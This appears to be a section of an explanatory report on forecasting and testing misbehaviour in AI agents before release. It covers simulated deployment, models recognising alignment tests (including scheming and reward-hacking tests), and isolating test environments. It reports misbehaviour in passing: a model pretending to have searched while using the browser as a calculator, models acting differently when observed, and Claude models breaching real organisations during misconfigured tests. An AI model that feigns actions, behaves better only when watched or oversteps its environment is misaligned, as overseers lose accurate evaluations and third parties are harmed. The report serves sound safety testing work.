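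The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the simulation with a fixed set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and the fixed prompts in 7. The team finalised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and the simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates than the fixed prompts' estimates in 6 of 9 categories.

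A simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did better than the fixed prompts and was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

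The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the production system. They calculate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

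A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Testers outside the company can use public conversations instead, but when the team tried this, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to one of 2.44.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a simulated humanoid, a language model can pick up signs of a test from the text and change its behaviour, so its failure rate in tests may differ from its failure rate in use. The model may behave better under observation, or worse if it treats the consequences as unreal.

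Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify finished transcripts as tests or real use, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched for reasoning about how it was being overseen. The table gives the share of transcripts in each case.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
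|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

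*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. These figures depend on the method. Questions that work well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, and which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in scores.

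Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it distinguishes tests from deployment, without questioning the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on that activity separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, stated recognition had little effect on behaviour, and only 5 of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point between supposedly monitored and unmonitored conditions. However, OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment tests, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*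 (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Testers therefore have to measure the effect for each model, for example by comparing its failure rates in more and less realistic versions of the same scenario.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of stated test recognition by a median of 47%. The researchers had used this same measure to revise the scenarios, and they had no firm evidence on whether models recognised tests without stating it. The changes also hid some opportunities for misbehaviour so well that the tested models missed them, which alone may explain a drop in failures after such a change. In May 2026,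 Anthropic announced an add-on that runs Petri's tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

### Keeping the test apart from real systems

Testing an agent with real tools would be most realistic, but its failures would do real damage. Williams and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of testing before release. For programming agents, they had another language model simulate the tools' replies. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code in a sealed container, a database of past replies and read-only versions of network services. A model that tried to tell real episodes from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

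A tester can also connect a test to the outside world by mistake. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Such a mistake is more dangerous in an adversarial search than in random testing, because the search deliberately collects situations in which the agent does harm. The agent may also act less cautiously if it treats real surroundings as simulated.

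The test machines should have no route to outside networks and hold no working passwords or keys, so that isolation doesn't depend on the agent's instructions or its understanding of the situation. Before the first episode and after every change to the set-up, the tester can run an ordinary program inside the environment that tries to reach the outside, and confirm that every attempt fails. A monitor on a separate machine can stop the episode at the first unexpected connection. Even read-only access is risky, because a request can carry private information out. Replaying recorded replies avoids that risk but is less realistic when the agent does something new.
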